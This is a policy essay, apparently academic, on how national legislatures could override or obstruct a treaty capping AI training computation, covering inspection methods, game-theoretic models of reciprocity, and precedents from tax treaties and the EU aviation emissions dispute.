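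The attacks had already interrupted inspections nearly three weeks before the law took effect. Araghchi also argued that entering the bombed sites was unsafe, as JURIST's *Iran to cooperate with UN nuclear watchdog despite security concerns* reports. Inspectors might have stayed out of those sites for months even without the law. The law's effect is clearer at undamaged places such as the Bushehr power station. Inspectors left Iran in early July and could not return to Bushehr until late August, after the council had approved a visit. Before the law, they had a right to inspect the plant without the council's approval.

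A spokesperson for the UN Secretary-General called Iran's decision "obviously concerning", according to Al Jazeera's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with IAEA*. On 28 August, Britain, France and Germany started a 30-day process to restore UN sanctions. They offered to postpone it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The sanctions returned at the end of September, though Iran, Russia and China disputed their legality. The three European governments had also objected to Iran's enrichment since 2019, so the sanctions were only partly a response to the law.

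In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November. By then inspectors had visited some undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones, and they could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Even if they have regained some access since, they still have to work out what happened to that material.

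They may eventually manage it, because uranium can be found and weighed years later. Computation leaves no such material, so an inspector who returns to a data centre after five months has to rely on records, and on any models the developer has kept, to learn what the chips were used for in the meantime.

### What AI verification needs from domestic law

Methods for checking compliance with an AI treaty range from simple counting to hardware that nobody has built yet. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that most of the approaches they reviewed would take years to develop, but that physical access could often substitute for technology.

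Inspectors could visit data centres now to count the chips and install cameras that would show if anyone removed them. They could compare the count with chip sales records, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. To check what the chips are doing, inspectors could ask the operator to keep a register of every job and then re-run a sample in a data centre that both governments trust. The aim is to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Interviews and whistleblower reports can reveal what equipment would miss, such as a second set of records.

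The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines most of these methods. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, require monitoring of those above 10²², and forbid keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary AI servers, so the authorities would need legal power to search small offices and university basements as well as the largest data centres.

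Each method needs a power that B's executive may not have, and B's legislature could remove that power with a short clause.

| Method | Domestic power needed | Clause that would disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre inspection | Entry for foreign inspectors, by warrant if the owner refuses, with penalties for obstruction | A minister may refuse any visit on security grounds |
| Chip records | A duty on makers, sellers and owners to register chips and report transfers | Owners of fewer than 10,000 chips need not register |
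| Location checks built into chips | Authority to require the feature in chips sold or used in B | No agency may require tracking functions in chips |
| Monitoring of computation | A duty to keep logs, and authority for inspectors to copy them and re-run jobs | No record of computation may leave the premises |
| Interviews | Release of staff from confidentiality agreements and secrecy laws | An employee may speak to inspectors only with the employer's consent |
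| Whistleblower reports | Protection from dismissal, lawsuits and prosecution for reporting to inspectors | Protection covers reports to B's own authorities only |

An exemption for owners of few chips would work much like the 80 per cent threshold in the American chemical statute. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might train a large model together. Four such sites would have about 20,000 chips between them, and none would appear in B's register.

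Existing laws could already block some of these methods. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which may need a licence. China's Data Security Law forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement agency without official approval, though it is unclear whether treaty inspectors would count as such an agency. California's frontier AI law of 2025 protects certain employees who report serious risks to state or federal authorities, but not those who report them to foreign inspectors. A law implementing a compute cap would need exceptions to laws like these, so a legislature could obstruct inspections just by leaving the exceptions out.

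### Legitimate reasons to limit an inspection

Some restrictions are meant to protect trade secrets, not to evade a treaty. A's inspectors may come from a country whose companies compete with B's developers, and a stolen copy of a leading model's weights could be worth billions of dollars. The 1998 American statute includes two sensible protections against this risk. The government and the OPCW can agree in advance which areas, computers and records at a plant inspectors may examine, and a company that loses a trade secret can claim compensation. An AI treaty could use both without giving anyone a veto over inspections.

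Privacy law can also limit inspections, because a data centre's records may include customers' names and what they typed into a chatbot. Inspectors checking a compute cap need to know how much computation each job used, but they seldom need to read the conversations. A law requiring operators to remove customers' text from the logs would therefore do little harm, as long as inspectors could still test whether a job recorded as serving customers was actually training a model.

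Constitutional limits on searches are harder to negotiate around. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner objects, though a judge can issue one under a neutral inspection plan without evidence of wrongdoing. The chemical weapons statute follows this approach for routine inspections. For a challenge inspection without the owner's consent, it requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The convention calls for states to give as much access as they can, but lets them take account of their constitutional rules on searches. The warrant requirement is therefore much easier to defend than the President's power to refuse.

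The requirement could still frustrate A. If A suspected a secret training run because of an intercepted message, it might have to show an American judge enough of the message to establish probable cause, and so reveal how it intercepts messages. Negotiators could reduce this problem by providing for frequent routine inspections, which a judge could approve without an accusation. American law can also delay access to business records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to contest a police demand for their guest registers before they face a penalty for refusing. A few days' delay would matter little for a list of chip sales, but more for a training run in progress.

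In many countries, people interviewed by inspectors may refuse to answer questions if their answers could lead to their own prosecution. If exceeding the cap were a crime, the engineers who knew most about an oversized run would have the strongest reason to stay silent. B's legislature could let prosecutors grant them immunity. If it refused, interviews would be less effective, but B would not have breached any obvious treaty duty.

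The wording of a restriction often determines whether it conflicts with the treaty. The 1998 Act normally keeps inspectors away from research, pricing and personnel data, but the rule begins "Unless required by the Convention", so the convention takes priority if inspectors need the data. The ban on sending samples abroad has no such exception, which leaves American officials who want to honour the convention much less room to do so.

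### A ban on removing logs

Suppose B keeps its compute cap of 10²⁵ operations and still admits A's inspectors. Its legislature then passes an Act that bars inspectors from removing logs, or copies of them, from a data centre, but lets them read the logs on a screen. The logs are automatic records of which chips worked on which job, and for how long.

One of B's data centres has 20,000 chips, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in training. Running continuously, the site performs about 6.9 × 10²³ operations a day and could reach the cap in about two weeks. Over the 90 days between inspections it could perform 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for six runs at the cap.

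Inspectors can still count the chips, match their serial numbers to sales records and check that the cameras were working. Electricity bills would show roughly how busy the site had been. If the site had only 2,000 chips, it could perform at most 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, so the count alone would show that it could not have exceeded the cap by itself in that time.

According to the on-screen logs, 15 per cent of the computation at the larger site went to training and 85 per cent to answering customers' questions. The training used 9.3 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the cap. A second site of the same size shows the same figures. If these were two halves of one run, the developer used almost 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice the limit. Inspectors could look for signs of this by comparing the two sets of logs minute by minute, but the Act requires the logs to stay in separate buildings,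 and handwritten notes of the totals would not show whether the sites were working on the same run.

The inspectors also can't take job records to a trusted data centre and re-run them, so they have only the operator's word that the other 85 per cent was customer work. At each site, that share is enough for more than five runs at the cap. The inspectors might not notice if someone changed the logs between visits.

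Inspectors could get around the last problem with a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. They could take away the hash of each log and recompute it on their next visit. A hash reveals almost nothing about a log's contents, but B's officials might argue that it is still a kind of copy. An amendment letting logs leave the premises but not the country would help more. Inspectors could then compare the two sites and re-run jobs at a third location in B, although A would have to trust the equipment there, much as other governments would have had to trust an American mobile laboratory.

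If the treaty promised inspectors copies of the logs, A could show that the Act breached it, perhaps that it was a material breach. If the treaty promised only "access to records", B would argue that reading them on a screen was access. A could not prove in either case that any run had exceeded the cap. Negotiators should therefore make sure the treaty lets inspectors copy logs and combine them with logs from other sites, and names a place where they can re-run jobs.

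## How the risk of an override affects other states' compliance

A's restraint depends on reciprocity, meaning that A complies on condition that B does too. If A cannot tell whether B's developers are keeping to the compute cap, it has less reason to restrain its own. A may also be reluctant to restrain them while B is plainly complying, if it expects B's legislature to lift the cap after the next election.

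Reputation can also give states a reason to keep a treaty. Finke argues that it would be great powers' main reason to comply with a compute cap if the signatories had no technical means of halting each other's AI development. But A would damage its reputation less by breaking a treaty that B had already broken, so this reason also weakens once A expects an override.

### A model of A's decision

Suppose A and B decide each year whether to keep to the cap. If both comply, each gets 3 points (R, for reward). If one defects while the other complies, the defector gets 5 (T, for temptation) and the other gets 0 (S, for sucker's payoff). If both defect, each gets 1 (P, for punishment). Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Robert Axelrod used these four payoffs in his computer tournaments around 1980.

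In any single year, each state does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Over many years, complying can be the better choice, because a state that defects gains 2 points that year (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 points in every later year (1 instead of 3) once the other state has stopped complying.

Now suppose that each year B's legislature has probability p of permanently overriding the cap, and that A values next year's payoff at d times this year's. If d is 0.8, 10 points next year are worth 8 points now to A. A must choose whether to comply before it knows if the override will happen that year. B's government complies unless its legislature prevents it, and any defection by either side ends cooperation permanently.

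Once cooperation has ended, A gets P every year regardless of what it did before, so only gains above P matter. Let V be the total gain above P that A expects from complying. With probability 1 − p, B complies as well, so A gains R − P and faces the same choice next year. With probability p, the override leaves A complying alone, and it loses P − S. Therefore:

V = (1 − p)(R − P + dV) − p(P − S)

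Solving for V gives:

V = [(1 − p)(R − P) − p(P − S)] / [1 − d(1 − p)]

If A defects instead, it gains T − P this year, provided that B complies, and nothing above P afterwards. Defecting is therefore worth (1 − p)(T − P). A complies if V is at least that much, which happens when:

d ≥ [(1 − p)(T − R) + p(P − S)] / [(1 − p)²(T − P)]

If government A has a d of 0.8 and the yearly risk of an override is 20 per cent, complying is worth about 3.9 points to A and defecting 3.2, so A complies. If the risk is 30 per cent, complying is worth 2.5 points and defecting 2.8, so A breaks the treaty first, even though B will probably comply that year.

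A is in a better position if it learns of the override in time to respond in the same year. It can then defect together with B and never gets S. The condition becomes:

d ≥ (T − R) / [(1 − p)(T − P)]

| Yearly risk of an override (p) | Least d without warning | Least d with warning | Chance of no override in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 59% |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 33% |
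| 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 17% |
| 0.4 | None below 1 | 0.83 | 8% |

Without warning, no d below 1 is enough once p exceeds about 0.36. If A does get warning and is patient enough, it can tolerate any p below 0.5. Warning only partly solves the problem, because an agreement that will probably end soon is still worth less to A.

The numbers are illustrative, and other payoffs would move the thresholds. If complying alone were much worse for A, with S at −5 instead of 0, the minimum d without warning at a 10 per cent risk would rise from 0.59 to 0.74. Nobody can measure p for a real legislature, so A's diplomats would have to guess it from opinion polls, party platforms and bills that may never pass.

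The model also treats the risk of an override by B's legislature as outside A's control, although in practice A's behaviour can change it. If A threatens to stop selling B chips, B's legislators may decide to leave the cap alone. If A prepares for an override by building spare data centres, B's legislators may take this as a sign that A plans to cheat, and vote for the override sooner. A would be tempted to prepare anyway. Finke expects developers to prepare before an agreement with a fixed end date expires, if they are confident that governments will not renew it. An election that the treaty's opponents are likely to win would give developers much the same reason to prepare.

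### Hidden violations, permanent leads and fear of AI

So far we have assumed that both sides see every violation. Suppose instead that B catches a violation by A with probability q each year. With the same payoffs and no risk of an override, A complies if d is at least 1 / (1 + q). This threshold is 0.50, as before, if B is certain to catch A, but it rises to 0.80 if B has only a one-in-four chance. With a 20 per cent risk of an override as well, no d below 1 is enough, even if A would have warning of the override. A law that obstructs inspectors can therefore weaken reciprocity on both sides. If A answered B's ban on removing logs with an identical ban, each state would find it easier to cheat and harder to trust the other.

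In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) think that reciprocity would fail for roughly this reason. They argue that checking other countries' compliance would require deep access to models, data and proprietary code, which governments and companies would be very unlikely to grant. They add that states cheat when a treaty threatens their security or prosperity, so American limits would let rivals catch up with or overtake the United States. Their argument about access is stronger against a treaty on how AI systems must behave than against a compute cap, because inspectors can count chips without reading anyone's code. They also note that the resources needed for advanced training are changing rapidly, which could weaken a cap over time. But if every state that felt threatened cheated, no arms control treaty would have lasted, and they do not estimate how often threatened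 states cheat.

A lasting lead in AI would change the model more. Suppose that if B overrides while A is complying, A never catches up and gets 0 in every later year instead of 1. At a 10 per cent risk of an override without warning, A now complies only if d is between about 0.64 and 0.91. If A is very patient, it defects, because it cares most about being behind permanently. At a 20 per cent risk, A does not comply at any value of d. With warning, the lowest d at which A complies at 20 per cent returns to 0.63. Warning matters far more here than in the original model because it lets A respond before it falls behind.

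If a state that defected alone could also keep its 5 points for ever, A would never comply, even with no risk of an override, because B could not punish it afterwards. It is uncertain whether an AI lead could last like this. Finke assumes from current trends that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. China could presumably close that gap, but perhaps not if AI systems did most AI research and the leading country's systems improved faster than everyone else's.

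Some governments might prefer mutual restraint to exceeding the cap alone, because they fear the technology itself. Suppose that A gets only 2 points from exceeding the cap alone, since its own oversized model might escape its control. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. A's only reason to exceed the cap is now the risk that B will do so and leave A complying alone. A therefore complies, however little it values the future, as long as the chance of an override in the coming year is at most 50 percent.

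Finke assumes that the signatories of a compute treaty would take AI about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s. That would make them more willing to accept inspections, but not necessarily make them prefer parity to winning. The United States and the Soviet Union feared nuclear war throughout that decade but kept building missiles. B's legislators may also fear AI less than the diplomats who negotiated the treaty, in which case they are playing the prisoner's dilemma while A is playing the stag hunt.

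### Do legislatures make commitments more credible?

The model takes the risk of an override as given. Political scientists disagree about whether a legislature's involvement in an agreement raises or lowers that risk.

Some argue that legislatures make a country's commitments less reliable. In 1988 Robert Putnam distinguished governments that choose to break an agreement from those that commit "involuntary defection" because they lose a vote at home and cannot deliver what they agreed. An election can remove the majority that supported a treaty, and legislators who answer to local voters may care little about the country's reputation abroad. If this is right, states should trust a country more when its executive can make and keep commitments without anyone else's approval.

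Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that a state's commitments are more credible when its legislature takes part in making them. A legislature left out of an agreement can still obstruct it later, when the executive needs money or a statute. If legislators take part from the start, other governments hear their objections before signature, and the legislators who approve the agreement are more likely to vote for what it requires. Martin found that EU members whose parliaments closely supervised EU policy, such as Denmark, tended to do better at putting European directives into national law. Denmark also has an efficient civil service, which may explain part of its record.

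Martin describes a Senate treaty as a costly signal. A President who does not expect the United States to comply has little reason to spend months collecting 67 votes when an executive agreement would bind the country just as firmly in international law. Other states can therefore learn something about American intentions from the President's choice of procedure.

Putnam and Martin disagree less than they seem to, because Putnam was mainly concerned with votes to approve an agreement and Martin with what happens after legislators have taken part. A legislature that is hard to persuade may be slow to join a treaty and equally slow to leave it. But this protects A only if undoing the commitment is as hard as making it. In the United States, undoing it is easier, because an ordinary statute can override a Senate-approved treaty in American courts. A should therefore pay less attention to how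 many senators voted for the cap than to how many votes the cap's opponents need to override it.

### Studies of treaties and legislatures

In political science, a veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. Edward Mansfield, Helen Milner and Jon Pevehouse studied trade agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 1999 and found that countries with more veto players were less likely to make them. This supports the view that legislatures make cooperation harder to begin, but it does not show whether the agreements that were reached were more reliable.

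Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel addressed that question more directly, using data on military alliances from 1919 to 1989. They found that non-democracies were more likely to violate an alliance after a new leader took power with different supporters from the previous leader's, but found no such effect in democracies. The result supports Martin's argument, since a new democratic leader usually has to persuade more people before changing course. But an earlier study by Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch found that democracies were less likely than other states to help their allies in war. Alliances are also an imperfect guide to a compute cap, because most require little of a legislature until a war begins, whereas the cap would restrain companies every day.

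Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* measured how long 7,966 American agreements from 1982 to 2012 stayed on the State Department's list of treaties in force. About 5 per cent were Senate treaties and the rest were executive agreements. A typical agreement had an estimated 15 per cent chance of ending during the period if it was a Senate treaty and a 50 per cent chance if it was an executive agreement. Senate treaties still lasted longer after Nyarko accounted for the President in office, the subject, the partner country and the President's support in the Senate.

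Most of these executive agreements had some congressional backing, often through a broad statute passed in advance. Earlier research estimated that Presidents made only 5 to 6 per cent of them on their own authority. Nyarko could not identify these but still found the difference after leaving out the shortest-lived tenth of the agreements. The comparison is therefore mostly between agreements that each had to pass a demanding vote and agreements that legislators approved more loosely.

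Nyarko also tried to test whether Senate treaties last because the difficulty of winning approval signals commitment. If so, the advantage should be largest when the President has little support in the Senate. The estimates imply that choosing a treaty reduced the risk of termination at any given time by about 73 per cent when support was low and 69 per cent when it was high. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and Nyarko calls the evidence preliminary. Presidents in this period always needed votes from the other party for a two-thirds majority, so the difficulty of winning approval never varied much.

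Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that many agreements end because the parties planned for them to end. Between 1957 and 1967, the United States made four successive agreements to supply Taiwan with farm goods, changing the products and quantities each time. Nyarko's method would count the expiry of such an agreement as a failure, although the cooperation continued. Koremenos examined 76 agreements involving the United States and found that executive agreements were much more likely than Senate treaties to have a planned end date. Executive agreements were also more likely to cover matters where the parties could not predict how the benefits would change.

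This objection is serious because the planned length of an agreement could explain much of Nyarko's result. Koremenos adds that a permanent treaty may last only because it requires little. She contrasts the convention against racial discrimination, which is vague and has no end date, with coffee agreements that lasted a few years each but required the United States to help police export quotas. A compute cap would be more like the coffee agreements, since it would require a lot from its parties in an unpredictable field.

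A study that relies on the list of treaties in force would also count a treaty as a success if Congress had overridden it without ending it, because the treaty would still be on the list. Another problem is that Presidents may send the Senate mainly agreements they expect to last. In that case, A could still be somewhat reassured when a President chooses a Senate treaty, but putting a fragile compute cap through the Senate would not make it more durable.

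From 1945 to 2004, states left multilateral treaties about 1,550 times, compared with roughly 32,000 ratifications, and some left only to join a revised version. The executive usually decides whether to leave. *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (Helfer, 2019) reports that 43 of 190 written constitutions mention leaving treaties, and that 39 of those require the legislature's approval for at least some exits. None of the 39 appears to let the legislature start a withdrawal itself.

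A legislature can pass a statute that forces the executive to withdraw from an international agreement. In 1986 Congress overrode President Reagan's veto of a sanctions law that directed him to end a tax treaty and an air services agreement with South Africa, and he promptly did so. The law also cut off South African Airways' flights within weeks, although the air services agreement required a year's notice, so it overrode the agreement for the rest of the notice period. A federal appeals court upheld the cutoff in 1987. This is unlikely to have made other governments trust the United States much less, because many of them had been demanding sanctions against apartheid.

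Sometimes legislators demand withdrawal without expecting it to happen. In 2013, Kenya's parliament passed a motion urging the country to leave the International Criminal Court, which had indicted President Uhuru Kenyatta. He did not act on it, and Kenya remained a member. Helfer describes the motion as part of a wider campaign against the court. Other states should therefore be careful about treating every hostile vote in a legislature as a sign that an override is near.

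When a state withdraws from a treaty, the reaction seems to come mostly from the treaty's other members. Averell Schmidt studied the treaties registered with the United Nations and found that after a state withdrew, its fellow members ratified fewer agreements with it. He attributes this to their direct experience of the withdrawal rather than to a reputation for unreliability among governments in general. An override might do more damage than a lawful exit because it breaches the treaty. But a few lines in a budget bill may attract less attention than a formal notice of withdrawal.

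### American tax-treaty overrides in the 1980s

Tax treaties show that states sometimes keep cooperating after a legislature overrides a treaty. In 1980 Congress decided to tax foreigners' profits from selling American real estate or shares in companies that mainly owned it. Several treaties exempted some of these profits. Congress let the exemptions continue until the end of 1984, and for up to two years longer where the United States had negotiated a new treaty. After that, the tax applied regardless of the old treaties.

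Congress gave less warning with the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which introduced a tax on profits that foreign companies took out of their American branches and denied treaty protection to many companies whose owners lived in a third country. Congress wanted to stop treaty shopping, in which, for example, an investor from a country without an American tax treaty sets up a company in a country that has one. In 1988 Congress added a provision to the tax code giving neither treaties nor tax statutes preferential status over the other, which confirmed that a later statute could prevail.

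Other governments protested, and in October 1989 the OECD adopted a Recommendation against overrides. The OECD noted that legislation "intended to nullify unilaterally" treaty obligations had undermined certainty in international taxation. It named no country, but the American statutes were the obvious examples. It also told its tax committee to report any action that would be a material breach. But the Recommendation provided no penalty, and members had reasons not to want one. Britain had overridden its own tax arrangement with Jersey in 1987, and Germany later did the same to its treaty with Turkey.

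The American overrides did not cause a general collapse of tax treaties. West Germany signed a new one with the United States in August 1989, two months after the OECD committee finished its report on overrides and before the Recommendation appeared. The Netherlands followed in 1992 with a treaty that contained detailed rules against treaty shopping. Tax lawyers have accused Congress of further overrides since the Recommendation, including through a 2017 minimum tax that affects payments to foreign affiliates.

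The model, in which one defection ends all cooperation, would have predicted more damage than occurred. The damage was limited partly because the treaties protected the partners' own companies. If the Netherlands had ended its treaty in protest, Dutch investors would have faced higher American taxes. The 1986 override also mostly affected investors from third countries, whom the partner governments had less reason to defend, and the long delay in the 1980 law gave those governments time to renegotiate. The size of the American market probably mattered too, since partners might have been less patient with a smaller country.

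These reasons would only partly help A and B. If B's legislature restricted A's access to its data centres under a benefit-sharing clause, A might well keep the rest of the treaty and renegotiate, as the tax partners did. A could not respond as calmly to an Act permitting larger training runs, because the cap on those runs is the main thing it gets from B. Tax authorities can also calculate what an override costs and refund the money later, but no one could return a lead in AI gained from larger training runs.

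### The aviation emissions dispute

In the aviation dispute, the EU made a large concession after the threat of a US statute, although the statute was not an override. From January 2012, the EU's emissions trading scheme covered every flight to or from an EU airport. An airline flying from Los Angeles to London had to hand over allowances for emissions from the whole journey, including the part over the United States and the Atlantic. American airlines challenged this in court, but the European Court of Justice upheld the scheme in December 2011.

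In October 2011, the House of Representatives voted to keep American airlines out of the EU's emissions trading scheme. The final version of the bill, the European Union Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act of 2011, became law in November 2012. It required the Secretary of Transportation to bar American airlines from taking part if a ban was in the public interest. Under a ban, airlines would have had to choose between breaking American law and paying EU fines of €100 for each tonne of emissions they had not covered with allowances.

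The Act did not contradict any US commitment. American officials argued that the EU was breaking international aviation rules by charging for emissions outside its own airspace. The dispute is therefore evidence about how a legislature's threat can affect another government's rules, and only indirect evidence about how an override affects treaty compliance.

The timing also complicates the story. The Senate passed its version of the bill in September 2012. On 12 November the European Commission proposed suspending the scheme for flights between Europe and the rest of the world. The House gave the bill final approval the next day, and President Obama signed it on 27 November. The EU had therefore begun to retreat before the Act became law, but when it could already anticipate it. The Secretary of Transportation never used the power it granted.

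Congress was only one source of pressure. More than 20 governments, including those of China, India and Russia, had objected to the scheme. In February 2012 China barred its airlines from joining without official permission, and Airbus warned that China was holding up orders for its aircraft. The first deadline for airlines to hand over allowances was April 2013, so the EU would soon have had to fine foreign airlines that didn't comply or admit that it could not.

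The Commission gave a different explanation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, had just set up a high-level group on aviation emissions, and the Commission said it wanted to give the group's talks a chance. ICAO agreed on a global scheme in 2016, but that scheme mainly requires airlines to offset growth in emissions, which is much less demanding than the EU's original plan. The EU has repeatedly extended its exemption for long-distance flights while continuing to charge for flights within Europe.

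It is hard to say how much of this the EU would have conceded without the American bill. China's threat to Airbus could have been enough by itself, and the talks at ICAO gave the EU a respectable reason to stop. But the bill made it harder to resist China, because the EU would have had to fight its two largest aviation partners at once.

The closest AI equivalent would be an American statute forbidding developers to give European regulators the safety information that the AI Act requires. The EU could respond by excluding the models from its market, fining the developers or narrowing the rule, much as it could with the airlines. Narrowing the commitment would be less useful to a treaty partner facing an override of the compute cap. The EU still reduced some emissions by limiting its scheme to flights within Europe, but A would gain little safety from capping only its own developers while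 B's were training larger models.

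## Whether and how an AI agreement should bind later legislatures

State A would find it easier to keep to the compute cap if State B's legislature could not override it, but B's voters may not want their representatives to give up that power. Both sides have good arguments, and their strength depends partly on the agreement, especially on who approved it and how a state can leave.

### The case for a power to override

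Voters should be able to change policy, so if B's voters elect a party that promised larger training runs, it seems undemocratic for the losing party's promise to stop them. Germany's constitutional court reasoned similarly when it upheld a law overriding a tax treaty. The best reply is that B can withdraw from the treaty with 12 months' notice, which would delay the new majority's policy no longer than many ordinary laws take. An override would avoid that delay but would break the treaty.

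This reply fails if the legislature cannot start a withdrawal. Usually only the executive can give notice, and a president who likes the cap may refuse. An override may then be the majority's only way to do what it was elected to do. Negotiators could remove much of this problem by having each state's implementing Act require the executive to give notice within, say, 30 days of a vote by the legislature. (American Presidents might dispute Congress's power to order this, though President Reagan complied when Congress ordered him to end two agreements with South Africa.)

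Scher and colleagues offer another reply in defending their draft agreement on superintelligence against the charge that it would help authoritarian governments. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. If so, rejecting the treaty would not leave the decision with voters. But B's legislature could regulate its own developers without a treaty, and Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of their plan, such as the tracking of researchers.

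Executives can sometimes commit a country without asking its legislature. An American President can make an agreement on his own authority, and British ministers can ratify a treaty without a vote in Parliament. It is hard to accuse legislators of breaking their word when they never agreed to the commitment. Asking them to approve it first would address this, but one approval may not be enough if the agreement can be amended later. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, amendments take effect when an Executive Council reaches consensus, and only the United States and China would sit on the Council at first. Canada's Parliament might approve the original text and later find Canada bound by an amendment that the Canadian government had opposed.

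The evidence about AI also changes quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a model trained at the cap would be as capable as one that needed about 240 times as much computation when the treaty began. The cap might then be far too loose, or research might have shown that such models are safe and the cap is pointless.

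B can respond to the first discovery without an override by setting a stricter limit of its own. It needs an override only to loosen the cap, and A can see the same evidence and agree to an amendment. B's legislators could answer that A may refuse for selfish reasons, for example because A's developers are behind and the cap stops B's from extending their lead. Any treaty that both sides must agree to change has this weakness.

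### The case against it

By the time B's legislature acts, A has complied with the treaty for two years. It may have cancelled training runs, admitted foreign inspectors and lost researchers to countries outside the treaty, and B cannot undo any of that. International law does not treat A as having consented to an override just because it knew the risk, which anyone making a treaty with a country like the United States can discover. B would also be worse off if it defended the override by saying that A knew the risk, because A would offer less for a promise that B had openly reserved the right to break.

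People in A also cannot vote in B, although a dangerous system trained there could harm them. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. If the cap reduces that risk, B's legislators are taking a risk on behalf of people who cannot vote them out, and a later election might not be able to undo the result.

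Opponents can reply that many national policies, such as those on carbon emissions, affect foreigners, who do not get a veto over all of them. They can add that delay may also do irreversible harm, for instance to a patient who dies before AI helps find a cure. The comparison with emissions is weaker once B has accepted a limit, because A is then asking B to keep a particular promise rather than claiming a general veto. The objection about delay is harder to answer because it depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the cap would reduce the risk, and researchers disagree about both.

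McBride and Thierer oppose joining such a treaty at all, arguing that limits would deprive the United States of a lead essential to its security. They think "illiberal nations" would never feel bound, so the United States should talk to other countries about safety but not bind itself.

Scher and colleagues accept part of this and list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But their agreement would also restrict China, whose developers could catch up with American ones at the cap but could not exceed it without cheating.

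If a rival cheats, B can suspend the treaty in response to a material breach, so it need not break the treaty itself. The objection is stronger if a state outside the treaty rapidly advances its AI, because no party has then violated the treaty and 12 months may be too long for B to wait. McBride and Thierer's argument also depends on how dangerous the technology is. They played down catastrophic risks in their January 2025 essay, but a lead is worth less if the leading country cannot control what it builds.

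Another worry is that an international limit on AI could restrict speech protected by the First Amendment. Congress would not need to override the agreement to prevent this, because American courts have accepted since *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot take away constitutional rights. A judge could refuse to apply the offending provision.

An override is hard to justify if the legislature approved the agreement and can start a withdrawal itself, and if the country can leave quickly enough in an emergency. Negotiators can influence all three conditions when they design the treaty.

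### Laws and votes before the agreement takes effect

A and B could agree that the cap will take effect only after each has enacted the laws needed to enforce it and sent the other a copy. This would prevent a failure to implement the cap, and it would expose any loopholes while A could still refuse to go ahead. Congress passed the American chemical weapons statute 18 months after the convention took effect, so other members learned of its exemptions only after they were bound. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires each party to pass whatever statutes it needs to punish forbidden research. A could enforce such a duty more easily before the treaty starts, when it can wait for B to act.

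The USMCA had a similar condition. The United States and Canada wanted Mexico to let workers choose their unions by secret ballot, and under an annex to the agreement, its start might be delayed until Mexico had legislated. Mexico passed the law in May 2019, and the agreement took effect in July 2020. The method would work for a compute cap too, but B's legislators may be less eager to limit their own companies than Mexico was to keep its access to the American market.

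The main drawback is delay, which would give developers a strong reason to finish their largest training runs while the legislatures were still debating. A and B could ask them to hold back in the meantime, but might have no power to make them. Passing the laws early also would not stop a later majority from repealing them.

Requiring both legislatures to approve the agreement would answer the complaint that executives acted alone and bring out objections early. But it might prevent any agreement. In 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. The treaty cannot enter into force unless the United States ratifies it, and in 2023 Russia withdrew its own ratification, citing the American failure to ratify.

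The two approvals may also differ in how much they reveal to the other country. China would learn from a contested vote in Congress which senators opposed the cap and how many colleagues they would need to persuade. A unanimous vote in the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress would show the United States little beyond what the Communist Party's leaders wanted at the time.

Approval by one legislature does not usually bind later ones. Neither Congress nor the British Parliament can pass an ordinary statute that its successors cannot repeal. Either could, however, state in the implementing Act that no later statute displaces the cap unless it names the treaty. A later legislature could ignore this clause, but judges would have a good reason to read an ambiguous statute in the treaty's favour. The clause would therefore help prevent accidental or half-hidden overrides, but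 it would not stop a majority willing to name the treaty and break it.

### Fixed terms and reviews

Finke recommends a five-year agreement to limit training computation. During that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions under which states could safely raise the limit. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

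A fixed term makes an override less tempting, because a majority elected in the fourth year can wait for it to expire. Any five-year term also includes an American presidential election, so American voters would have some say before each renewal. The drawback is that everyone knows when the agreement might end. Finke points out that the renewal date would give companies and other interested groups an obvious time to pressure governments.

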